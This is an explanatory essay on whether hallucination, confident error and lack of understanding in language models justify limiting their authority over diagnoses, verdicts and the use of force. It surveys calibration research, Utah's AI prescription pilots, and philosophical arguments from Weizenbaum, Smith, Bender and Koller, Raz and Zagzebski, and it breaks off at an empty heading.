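# Hallucination, confident error and lack of understanding in language models as reasons to limit their authority

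## What confident error, understanding and authority mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people consult them about things like symptoms and contracts. The models sometimes state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same assured prose they use for truths. Many people also hold that the models do not understand what they write. Both complaints bear on whether such a system should ever have the authority to make the final decision on a diagnosis, a court judgment or the use of force. People who argue about this often mean different things by "hallucination", "confidence" and "authority", so some of their disagreement is only about the words.

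### How a model produces an answer

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) well. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the result as an approximation of how language tends to continue from what came before, rather than a table of stored replies. Developers then adjust the same weights by training the model further on sample answers to instructions and on the preferences of human raters.

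When a user types a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The answer is therefore one of many the model could have produced, and asking again may produce a different one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong, when researchers asked for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai. Many products now run a web search first and add the results to the model's input, but the model still generates its answer token by token.

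Pretraining text carries no true-or-false labels, as OpenAI notes, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. It can learn grammar almost perfectly because grammar follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none, so the model can produce a well-formed sentence with a wrong date in it. Fluency is some evidence of knowledge in people, who tend to hesitate or go vague when they don't know a subject well, but a model's fluency provides little such evidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None gave a correct answer, such as the Production Guild of Great Britain, or said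 that it did not know.

### Hallucination and its neighbours

A hallucination is a plausible, specific and false statement that a model presents as fact. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, which counts an output as hallucinated only if it conflicts with the model's training data or with the text in front of it. For example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 might name Tokyo when asked late in 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is false, but it agrees with the training data, so it isn't a hallucination under this definition. If the same model praises the collection of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, it is hallucinating. The paper separates the two errors because newer information would fix the Olympics answer, while fixing the bookstore answer requires a model that can decline to reply. The wider definition is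 more useful for questions of authority, because a false statement about a drug does the same damage whether the model made it up or learned it from an outdated leaflet.

Ordinary mistakes are failures of working-out, such as a slip in a sum, a miscount of the letters in a word, or a bad inference from correct facts. A reader who redoes the step can find the fault. An invented court case offers no step to redo, and the reader has to look outside the answer to discover that the case does not exist. (The border is not sharp, since a botched calculation also ends in a false statement.)

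Omissions are a separate problem. A list of side effects that leaves out the dangerous one may contain only true sentences, so checking those sentences won't reveal the omission.

Much of the literature also counts unfaithfulness to a supplied document as hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says a regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine when the article reports its approval. An unfaithful answer can still be true. If a document wrongly places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town, and a model asked what the document states answers "Paris", it gives the real location but misreports the document. Such an answer doesn't help a clerk who needs an accurate summary of a witness statement.

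A confident error is a wrong answer given without any sign of doubt, or with high stated or measured confidence. The category is broader than hallucination and also includes, for example, a wrong dosage calculation stated firmly. A wrong guess about a birthday, such as "Possibly 10 September, but I am not sure", is not a confident error because the stated doubt gives the reader a reason to check.

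### Confidence, calibration and abstention

"High confidence" can refer to three separate things. The first is the probability inside the model. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability the model assigns to each option, such as 0.9 for B. For longer answers they use proxies, either averaging the probabilities of the tokens or asking the question ten times and counting how often the answers agree. The second is the number a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. The model generates a figure like "73%" the same way it generates the rest of the answer, and the figure need not match any internal quantity. The third is tone, such as the difference between "definitely" and "it may be that".

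Most users see only a model's tone, which is a poor guide to its internal probability. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that the internal confidence behind the same hedging word varies substantially between sets of questions, and differs little from one word to another. Stated numbers are not much more reliable. Across 30 models, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found only a weak average link between reported and internal confidence, though the link was stronger on easy items. Readers' interpretations add further imprecision. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked people in seven languages how sure a model sounded. English readers gave each phrase a range about 23 percentage points wide on average,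 and Japanese readers heard less certainty in the strongest phrases than readers of the other languages did.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, half with 80% confidence and half with 60%. If it gets 80 right in the first group and 60 in the second, it is perfectly calibrated. If it gets only 60 and 50 right, it is overconfident by 20 points in the first group and 10 in the second. Researchers call the average gap, here 15 points or 0.15, the expected calibration error.

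A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. One that picks at random among four options and reports 25% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration also doesn't show which answers are wrong. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 20 will be wrong, and they will have the same confidence as the other 80. To tell them apart, a user needs the model to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which researchers measure separately from calibration. Terranova and colleagues found that the further training that makes a model follow instructions generally made its internal probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but worsened their calibration.

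Their comparison covered 23 small and medium-sized openly available models, so it does not show how the largest systems behave. On multiple-choice questions, the internal probabilities were the best calibrated measure and the stated percentages were the worst. When the models wrote free answers, the average calibration error was about 0.54 for token probabilities and 0.49 for hedged wording, which makes both measures nearly useless as warnings.

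Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. OpenAI illustrates the effect this can have by comparing two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. Their shares of correct answers were similar, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong ones.

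How readily a model should abstain depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 75%. A model can follow that rule only if its confidence is roughly calibrated, because an overconfident model will answer questions it should pass to a person.

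### Understanding

Understanding is the hardest of these terms to define. It can usefully be defined as a grasp of how the facts of a subject relate to each other that lets one explain, apply and predict in new cases, though philosophers dispute what such a grasp requires. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. Lin holds that current models have a good deal of functional understanding in bounded domains but no experiential understanding. The dispute over models' authority is partly about which kind a decision-maker needs.

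### Two kinds of authority

A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something, while a speed limit gives a driver a reason to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls the doctor a theoretical authority and the body that sets the speed limit a practical one. The dispute over how much authority to give language models requires a similar distinction.

A source has epistemic authority when others have good reason to accept its word. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts a definition that is relative to a person and a subject. A source is an authority for someone on a subject if it is in a substantially better position to know about that subject, it can help, and the person rightly recognises this. A pharmacist can therefore be an authority for a patient but not for a pharmacologist. Some philosophers also require an authority to hold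 beliefs and be able to give its reasons, which would probably exclude today's machines. Others, including Lange, require only reliable superiority, and on that view some AI systems already qualify. Lange still worries that these systems can be confidently wrong, without the hesitation, self-doubt and inspectable reasoning that human experts usually show when they make mistakes.

Decision authority is the power to make a choice that takes effect without someone else's approval. It and epistemic authority often belong to different people, sometimes by design. In a jury trial, the expert witness knows more about ballistics than anyone else in the room, but the jury decides the verdict. So proving that a model deserves belief would not by itself show that it should make decisions, and people who distrust what it says may still accept its decisions when the stakes are low.

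Decision authority also comes in degrees. A drug prescription shows the range:

| The model... | What it does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| informs | explains what a drug does and what its risks are | chooses the treatment and writes the prescription |
| recommends | proposes a drug and a dose | approves or rejects the proposal before it takes effect |
| decides subject to review | issues the prescription | checks afterwards, in every case or in a sample |
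| decides alone | issues the prescription | nothing, unless someone complains |

The US state of Utah is testing the middle of this ladder on real patients. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a one-year pilot in which a system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample once a week. The system can choose only among preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne.

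The step from approval to review is bigger than it may look, because daily review can stop a bad pattern within a day, but by then the patient already has the cream. Another Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions, gives a sense of how many cases this could affect. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That leaves six or seven requests in every hundred that the system would have renewed and the physician would not. A physician can stop these renewals while the system only recommends, but if review comes afterwards, they go out before a physician sees them. Some of these disagreements may be the physician's error rather than the system's. About three months into the pilot, the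 Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the disagreements reported so far between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board nevertheless signed a letter of concern in April 2026, to which the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replies.

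Neither pilot reaches the highest level of authority. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription is issued under the licence of a named physician, who is responsible for it. In the later stages, that physician may not have seen the prescription before it was issued, so a person can remain responsible for a decision the machine made.

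### The argument in premises

In these terms, the case against giving models the final say runs as follows.

1. Language models make confident errors.
2. These errors differ from human errors in ways that matter, for example in how hard they are to foresee or to notice.
3. A system that errs in this way should not have the final say when the stakes are high.

Language models should therefore not have the final say over diagnoses, court judgments or the use of force. A model can have the final say even when its decisions are subject to review, if the review comes too late to undo the harm. Review can correct an acne prescription, but it cannot bring back someone killed by a weapon.

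People hold three competing views of this argument. They all object to premise 3, but for different reasons, and they disagree about how much premises 1 and 2 matter.

Some people hold that systems without understanding should not make decisions. They accept the argument's conclusion but think premise 3 gives the wrong reason for it. In their view, a model's lack of understanding disqualifies it, and its errors are a symptom of that lack. To them, a model that almost never erred would still be unfit to judge a defendant, so they would accept the conclusion even if premise 1 were false.

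Those who want authority to follow measured performance reject premise 3 outright, because physicians and judges make confident errors too and someone has to decide. They ask whether the model does better or worse than the human comparator, meaning the person or procedure that would otherwise decide. They accept premise 2 only to the extent that the differences affect results. The philosophical basis for this position is what Lange calls the track-record argument, which holds that if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing your own judgment into its verdict risks making you less accurate. Lange does not accept that argument for AI and thinks users should weigh a system's output together with their own reasons.

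The remaining view rests on premise 2. Its holders think the kind of error can justify limits even when a model performs well on average, because the same flaw can recur in every hospital that uses the model. They find premise 3 too simple, since it is based on the stakes alone and not on whether anyone can catch and undo the error. They could let a model prescribe acne cream with light review and still require a physician to approve a chemotherapy dose before a nurse gives it.

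## The view that systems without understanding should not decide

People who hold this view think some decisions should stay with humans however accurate machines become. They need an argument that would still hold if models stopped hallucinating, because any objection based on errors weakens as errors become rarer. They have offered several, and the best known is decades old.

### Tasks that computers ought not to have

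In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program called ELIZA. It looked for keywords in whatever the user typed and used fixed rules to turn the sentence into a reply. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's words as questions. For example, if a sentence contained "everybody", the program could ask who in particular the user was thinking of. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can plausibly seem to know almost nothing about the world. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes him expressing alarm at how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program.

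Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) sets no limit on how intelligent a computer could become, as Weizenbaum pointed out in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), a reply to a hostile review. The book grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may be correct, though "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Weizenbaum held that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans", a line quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025).

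Weizenbaum thought a computer's intelligence would always be alien to ours in some range of human affairs, because its history differs from that of a person who grew up among other people. Matters in that range call for what he named choosing, as opposed to deciding. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computation that someone can program, while choosing comes from judgment and draws on things like emotion. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, gives law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as examples.

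Weizenbaum objects to an alien intelligence deciding even when it gets the answer right, and his reasons are clearest in the case of therapy. He points out that a lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders but does the patient terrible harm. He believed that patients treated by a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects, and that the resulting picture of what a human being is would do too much harm to the whole culture. His argument that systems without understanding should not decide therefore depends on what it does to people to be handled by something that can't see them as whole persons.

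John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, rejected both parts of this view. *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (McCarthy, 1976) cites people who are both deaf and blind, who develop views of the world surprisingly similar to other people's despite very different experience. The example is weaker than it looks, because those people still have bodies, needs and families, and a computer has none of these. McCarthy's other argument is harder to answer. He asked what could be immoral about a program for psychiatric treatment that had passed medicine's customary tests for efficacy and side effects. If lobotomy destroys essential parts of a personality, he argued, then it doesn't cure people, and a proper test would show that.

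Weizenbaum's argument is partly a prediction about outcomes. He believed that machine therapy would damage people's self-image as a side effect, but he gave no evidence. Researchers could look for this harm, and if they found none, his objection to machine therapy would lose most of its force. He also claimed that a correct decision can rest on an unacceptable basis, which isn't a prediction, but he said less about why.

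### Reckoning and judgment

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith tried to define the unacceptable basis for decisions. Smith uses "reckoning" for the manipulation of representations by a system that does not grasp what they are about. Judgment, in contrast, is the thought of a being that knows there is a world beyond its descriptions, corrects them when they conflict with the world, and cares whether they do.

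In Smith's example, someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, but a trickster swaps the stick just before the computer does so, and the file goes to the wrong one. drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), a review that quotes the passage at length, explains that Smith thinks this is more than a slip because the computer cannot distinguish the particular stick its user meant from whatever is in the slot. A hospital program that orders a drug for the patient in bed 4 has the same problem if a porter has moved the patients around. Engineers can have it check a wristband as well, but that gives it another description to match. A nurse who knows the patient has that particular person in mind, and would stop on seeing a stranger in the bed.

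Hauser's review of Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* describes an older kind of system, a rule-based program that might recommend boiling a kidney to clear an infection. Boiling does kill the bacteria, but nothing in the program is answerable to the world, and it has no stake in whether the patient survives. It doesn't "give a damn", a phrase Smith took from the philosopher John Haugeland.

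The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes Smith as terrified that people will rely on reckoning in situations that require genuine judgment, and that, impressed by machines' abilities, they will start to expect only reckoning from each other. Hauser reports that Smith's remedy is always to build human judgment into the use of these systems. Smith would not think it enough for the system to explain itself, because an explanation reduces a very detailed computation to a few crude concepts, and Smith thought this reduction caused much of the harm.

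The missing premise could be one of two claims. The first is that systems that don't care about the world will sooner or later fail badly in situations nobody foresaw. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about errors, so a long record of good decisions in strange situations would count against it. Mitchell, who agrees with Smith, acknowledges that reckoning has already produced gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex code and predictions of protein structure. The second claim is that some people are entitled to have their case decided by someone who cares about the outcome. This would hold at any error rate, but Smith's account of how a mind refers to objects doesn't establish it.

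The word "judgment" makes it easy to slide from one premise to the other. The drossbucket review complains that the idea is hard to pin down, because Smith uses the word for a fairly specific ability to take objects as objects and also for wisdom, prudence and even virtue. A system might acquire much of the ability without the virtue, as many people have. Hauser notes that racism and sexism existed in people long before anyone found them in algorithms, and wonders what that means for a proposal to use human judgment as the safeguard. Smith can fairly answer that judgment is a standard to which human thinking should aspire, and that a biased judge can be criticized for falling short of it, though this may not help a defendant before that judge.

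### Form without meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argue that a language model trained only on text can't learn meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker can use it to communicate, for example that they want the window open. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. They argue that more text wouldn't help a system that has seen only expressions, because the text doesn't contain the *i* that goes with each *e*.

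Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and it eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building it. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it repeats something B used to say in similar-looking exchanges: "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who is holding a couple of sticks and begs for advice, which the octopus cannot give. When Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, a language model of the time, it replied,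 "You're not going to get away with this!"

Real models sort words somewhat as the octopus does. Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that they represent words as points in a space with many dimensions, with related words close together. Bender and Koller accept that this similarity reflects meaning, but only weakly, much as grammar does.

Bender and Koller also limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text, which people who use the argument tend to forget. They allow that a system might learn some meaning if its training data pairs text with photographs, or code with tests that specify the code's output, because the system then has some contact with what the text is about. Developers now train their models on images and human ratings as well as text, so the original argument no longer describes the systems proposed for use in hospitals. Whether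 those systems understand is partly a question for experiment, and current chatbots can readily suggest what to do about the bear attack in Bender and Koller's thought experiment.

Bender and Koller draw no conclusion about who should decide. To reach one, a critic has to add that a source which doesn't know what its words refer to will fail when the stakes rise, and that listeners won't notice in time because they do the interpreting themselves. Both additions concern reliability. Bender and Koller concede that accurate machine translation may turn out not to require understanding, so by their definition a system could lack understanding and still do a demanding job well. Their octopus thought experiment therefore can't justify a limit on authority that would still apply when error rates are low.

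Bender and several co-authors introduced the best-known phrase in this debate, "stochastic parrots", in 2021, and it has since become a slogan for the claim that models merely repeat. According to Lin, it originally stood for a much broader critique, which covered the size of the models, the origins of their training data and the harms of synthetic text that looks human, as well as the claim that models stitch words together without reference to meaning. The broader critique bears more directly on authority, because it concerns what happens when people take text for someone's considered word when nobody stands behind it. Lin separates a system's competence at tasks from its agency, and a system might one day be extremely competent without being an agent that people could hold to its word.

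### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar must keep track of the truth to steer people away from it. In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued that "bullshit" describes ChatGPT's output better than "hallucination" does, since hallucinating implies misperceiving the world and the model perceives nothing.

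"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. It argues that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit whether or not the model has intentions. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it has no intention to tell the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing human-like text. Either way, the paper argues, it is indifferent to truth, even when what it writes is true. Because this argument doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong, it appeals to people who want a limit on the model's authority that better accuracy wouldn't remove.

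It may not support such a limit. The first half would also apply to a thermometer, which has no intention to tell the truth about the temperature, yet people rely on thermometers. Hicks and his colleagues recognize the difficulty and answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces what look like statements. That is a good reason not to take a model's word as one would a friend's. But a patient doesn't need the model to be sincere if somebody has checked how accurate it has been, as people do with thermometers.

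The second half holds less well now, because it depends on what developers design models to do. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) counts an answer to a factual question as bullshit if the speaker has not first assessed whether it is true. By that standard language models, like people, can bullshit but need not if they have suitable guardrails. A developer who rewards a model for checking its answers and admitting ignorance makes it less indifferent to truth in Fisher's sense, whether or not the model cares about truth.

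So the charge of indifference mainly concerns epistemic authority. To extend it to decision authority, its supporters need a further premise, that nobody should be subject to a decision by something that isn't trying to get it right. Many people find this compelling about judges. If a judge sentences a defendant by tossing a coin and happens to give exactly the sentence the law prescribes, the defendant still has a complaint. Weizenbaum had this comparison in mind when he wrote that computers can "flip coins in much more sophisticated ways" than people can. But a good model's output, unlike a coin's, depends on the facts of the case, so the complaint applies to the model only if it rests on something else that both lack.

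### Being owed an answer

Among other things, they lack anyone for the defendant to argue with. In a 1972 passage that *The Limits of Computation* reprints, Weizenbaum warned that nobody would be responsible for the machine's output any longer, and that people would have no basis for challenging it. This complaint doesn't depend on a theory of meaning or of minds.

1. Whoever takes away a person's liberty, livelihood or life owes that person a justification.
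2. To justify a decision, someone has to give the reasons for it, listen to objections, be able to change it, and take the blame if it was wrong.
3. A language model can write out reasons and respond to objections, but it can't take the blame, because it has nothing to lose and no standing among the people it judges.
4. A decision that a model makes alone therefore deprives the person of something they were owed, even if the decision is correct.

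Hallucination appears nowhere in this list. A model that never stated a falsehood would satisfy premise 3 just as well as a careless one.

Legal and moral philosophers have developed several versions of this view. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), hold that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. A model can't meet this condition because, unlike a juror, it could never be a defendant. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that with a fully autonomous weapon, neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine can be. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), finds the case for a right to a human decision unpersuasive and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated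 machine decision would serve people better. Some laws already provide for human review of automated decisions, but a legal right can exist for many reasons, so these laws don't settle which of these writers is correct.

The view is most defensible when it rests on answerability, because the wrong then lies in the relation between the person affected and whoever decides. But a system could understand a great deal and still have no standing to take blame, so the objection is no longer exactly that the system lacks understanding.

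### Instruments, excuses and signatures

Hospitals already trust patients' lives to devices that understand nothing. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and, when it detects a deadly rhythm, delivers a shock within seconds without anyone's approval. High stakes alone therefore don't require the decision-maker to have understanding. If they did, surgeons would have to stop implanting these devices, which would be absurd.

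Defenders of the view reply that people have already made the important choices. Engineers and cardiologists settled which rhythms justify a shock, a doctor explained the device, and the patient agreed to it. The device applies their rule to a narrow range of inputs, so in Weizenbaum's terms it decides but doesn't choose. A model that sentences a burglar has to work out what matters in the case, such as how much weight to give an abusive childhood, because nobody has fixed that beforehand. The reply succeeds, but it concedes that machines may make life-and-death decisions wherever people have agreed on a rule and can inspect it. It also leaves unclear whether a model may decide the many cases in which it applies a guideline that is mostly precise.

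Another objection is that human officials often make up their reasons after deciding. A judge may dislike a defendant on sight, settle on a sentence and then find precedents for it. If so, the defendant never receives the actual reasons for the decision, and courts rarely supply what premise 2 describes. A model's explanation would be no worse in this respect.

The usual answer is that stated reasons are useful even when they didn't produce the decision, because the judge is committed to them. A lawyer can show that the reason is bad in law, or that the same judge ignored it last week, and a higher court can overturn the decision. But a machine's stated reasons can be challenged in the same way. An appellant could even run the model again with one fact changed, such as the defendant's name, and see whether the sentence changes, which nobody can do with a judge. Reason-giving by itself is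 therefore little ground for preferring people. The remaining difference is blame, since a judge who gives dishonest reasons can lose a reputation or a job, and that prospect is supposed to keep judges careful.

The natural response is to make a person answer for the machine's decisions. Utah's prescription pilots do this by making a named physician responsible for each prescription. Employers answer for their staff and ministers for their departments, so it seems a person can sometimes answer for a decision someone else made.

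People who hold this view think a human signature on a system's decision is not enough. If a patient asks why she got one drug and not another, a physician who never saw the case can apologise, pay damages or give up the licence, but can't tell her why. Smith sets a stricter standard, that people should use reckoning systems only if they are prepared to take responsibility for every piece of data and every inferential step. Hardly any physician meets that standard for a laboratory test, so it is too strict as a general rule. Sparrow worries about fairness, because blaming someone for an act they could neither foresee nor prevent makes them a scapegoat.

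Ministerial responsibility suggests a middle course. A minister can answer for a decision someone else made by calling for the file, hearing the complaint and reversing the decision if it was wrong. This works if the minister has the power to reverse it, enough information to form an independent opinion, and time to act before the harm is done. If a human reviewer met the same conditions, a model could make the initial decision and the affected person would still get most of what premise 2 requires.

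The conditions fit some decisions much better than others. A benefits office can restore a payment, and a court can release a prisoner but can't give back the months served. A killing can't be reversed, so a human would have to take responsibility before force is used. A diagnosis takes nothing away from the patient, who can ignore it or get a second opinion and who wants above all for it to be right. If she prefers the machine's opinion to the doctor's, she can waive whatever claim she has to a human one, whereas a defendant usually can't choose the court. A duty to answer to the patient gives no reason to overrule her choice, though Weizenbaum would have rejected the waiver because he feared for the culture as well as for her.

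Even in court, withholding decisions from models has a drawback that grows as models improve. Suppose that judges convict 30 innocent people in every 1,000 defendants and that a model would convict 10. Keeping the decision with judges would then mean 20 more wrongful convictions so that a human being answers for each verdict. Some defenders accept this because they think reducing the total number of errors does not justify denying any defendant what he or she is owed. Others would have the model recommend and the judge decide, hoping to keep both accuracy and answerability. This works only if judges follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A judge who always follows the model is answerable in little more than name, and one who overrules it when it is right would bring back some of the 20 wrongful convictions.

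## The view that authority should follow measured performance

People who hold this view would look first at the 20 extra wrongful convictions. They accept that language models hallucinate and may understand nothing, but they don't think either failing should bar a model from deciding, because the person who would decide instead is also unreliable. Witnesses misremember faces. People asked why they did something often make up a reason and sincerely believe it, which psychologists call confabulation. If confident error disqualified a decision-maker, nobody could serve as a judge. Supporters therefore ask how often the model goes wrong compared with whoever would otherwise decide, and how much damage follows. Aziz Huq's case for well-calibrated machine decisions fits this view.

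### The cost of refusing

Keeping a person in charge can also cause harm, even though it can look like the cautious choice. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) cites an estimate by Johns Hopkins researchers that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans a year. The figure indicates how much harm a better diagnostician could prevent, but not whether a language model would be a better diagnostician, since a model would catch only some of these errors and would add its own.

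Suppose that a person who decides 1,000 cases errs in 50 of them, that a model errs in 30, and that every wrong decision does the same harm. Refusing the model then leaves 20 more people with a wrong decision. But the model may err in cases the person would have got right. If both err in the same 10 cases, switching to the model spares 40 people and harms 20 others. Those 20 can identify the model as the source of the harm, whereas if the model were refused, the 40 would never learn that a better decision had been available. Supporters think this makes the 40 easier to overlook but doesn't weaken their claim.

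The physician Robert Wachter brought this kind of reasoning to a wide audience in a New York Times essay in January 2026, part of which appears in Up@dawn 2.0's *Stop Worrying, and Let A.I. Help Save Your Life* (2026). As Wilkes summarises the essay in *The Irreplaceability of Experience and Reflection*, doctors constantly ask each other for advice and accept a small risk that it is bad, so they could give AI the same leeway. This comparison supports using a model as an adviser, because a doctor who consults a colleague still makes the decision. But Wachter wants regulators to vet AI closely for accuracy when it acts alone or is built into devices like insulin pumps and surgical robots, where a mistake can be catastrophic and a physician can do little to check the result.

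### The track-record argument

Supporters also have an argument, from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, for following a better source completely, without mixing in one's own opinion. Writing about political authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz held that the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other person would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority than by deciding alone. His example is a decision about whether to sell some shares.

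1. You have to sell the shares or keep them. All you know about a certain financial adviser is that she gets such decisions right more often than you do.
2. When the two of you agree, it makes no difference whose judgment you follow.
3. When you disagree, she is right more often than you are.
4. Each time you let your own judgment win a disagreement, you therefore lower your chance of being right.
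5. You do best if her judgment replaces yours.

To illustrate the size of the effect with made-up numbers, suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time, you are right 70% of the time, and your mistakes are unrelated to hers. In 100 decisions, you will both be right in 63, she alone will be right in 27, you alone in 7, and you will both be wrong in 3. If you always follow her, you make 10 mistakes. If you toss a coin whenever you disagree, you make 20, fewer than the 30 you would make alone but twice as many as she makes.

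The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended the argument from action to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she calls the result the pre-emption thesis, which holds that the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons on the matter instead of being added to them. She mainly wanted to defend traditional human authorities, including religious ones, but she allows that an object such as a GPS system can be authoritative too. A driver who overrules the GPS on a hunch will probably arrive later, even though the device has no beliefs about roads.

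The argument depends heavily on the words "all you know". A doctor may know that her patient stopped taking a drug yesterday, which the model's records do not show. That gives her a specific reason to think she is right in this disagreement, whatever the model's general record. If there are two options and mistakes either way are equally bad, overruling the model improves results as long as she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it. Lange, who rejects full deference, also allows users not to defer when they have evidence the system probably didn't take into account. The argument therefore allows overruling a better source because of information it lacked, but not because of a general feeling of confidence.

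In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren objects that someone unsure what to believe can suspend judgment, whereas an investor who doesn't decide has in effect kept the shares. In the example above, if you believed the adviser only when you agreed with her and otherwise suspended judgment, you would hold 3 false beliefs instead of 10, but you would also give up the 27 true ones that she alone got right. Zagzebski answers that the authority can suspend judgment too, so you should believe or suspend judgment as the authority advises.

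Her answer works for an expert who knows when the evidence is inconclusive, but it is much weaker for a language model that rarely answers "I don't know." If a model's answers sound equally firm whether they are right or wrong, the user's disagreement may be the only warning. Many decisions also have something like Keren's third option. For example, a doctor who disagrees with a model can often order another test.

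Keren's other objection ends up helping supporters of this view. He imagines Al, who is very likely to be wrong about some question, and Sue, a second-year student who is slightly less likely to be wrong. Al has no good reason to believe Sue, because she is still probably mistaken. But Keren notes that very different moral theories agree that people may take the best action available to them. So a source must be reliable to deserve belief, but it only needs to be better than the alternatives to be the best choice for a decision that can't wait. At three in the morning in a small hospital, the alternative may be an exhausted junior doctor.

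In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann considers another objection to full deference, that it leaves people defenceless against absurd advice, such as a physician's prescription of 4,000 pills an hour or a calculator's display of 2 + 2 = 5. He replies that an expert's judgment displaces only those of a layperson's reasons that fall within the expert's subject. A patient needs no pharmacology to see that nobody can swallow 4,000 pills an hour, and so can still reject the prescription. Grundmann adds that sounding absurd is not by itself a reason to reject a claim. If someone added 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator, the rope would stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, though most people guess the gap would be close to zero.

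This protects people from outrageous errors but does little to protect them from hallucinations, which are plausible by definition. A patient can reject an instruction to take 4,000 pills, but a dose of 40 milligrams looks as ordinary as the correct dose of 4 milligrams.

### An authority without beliefs

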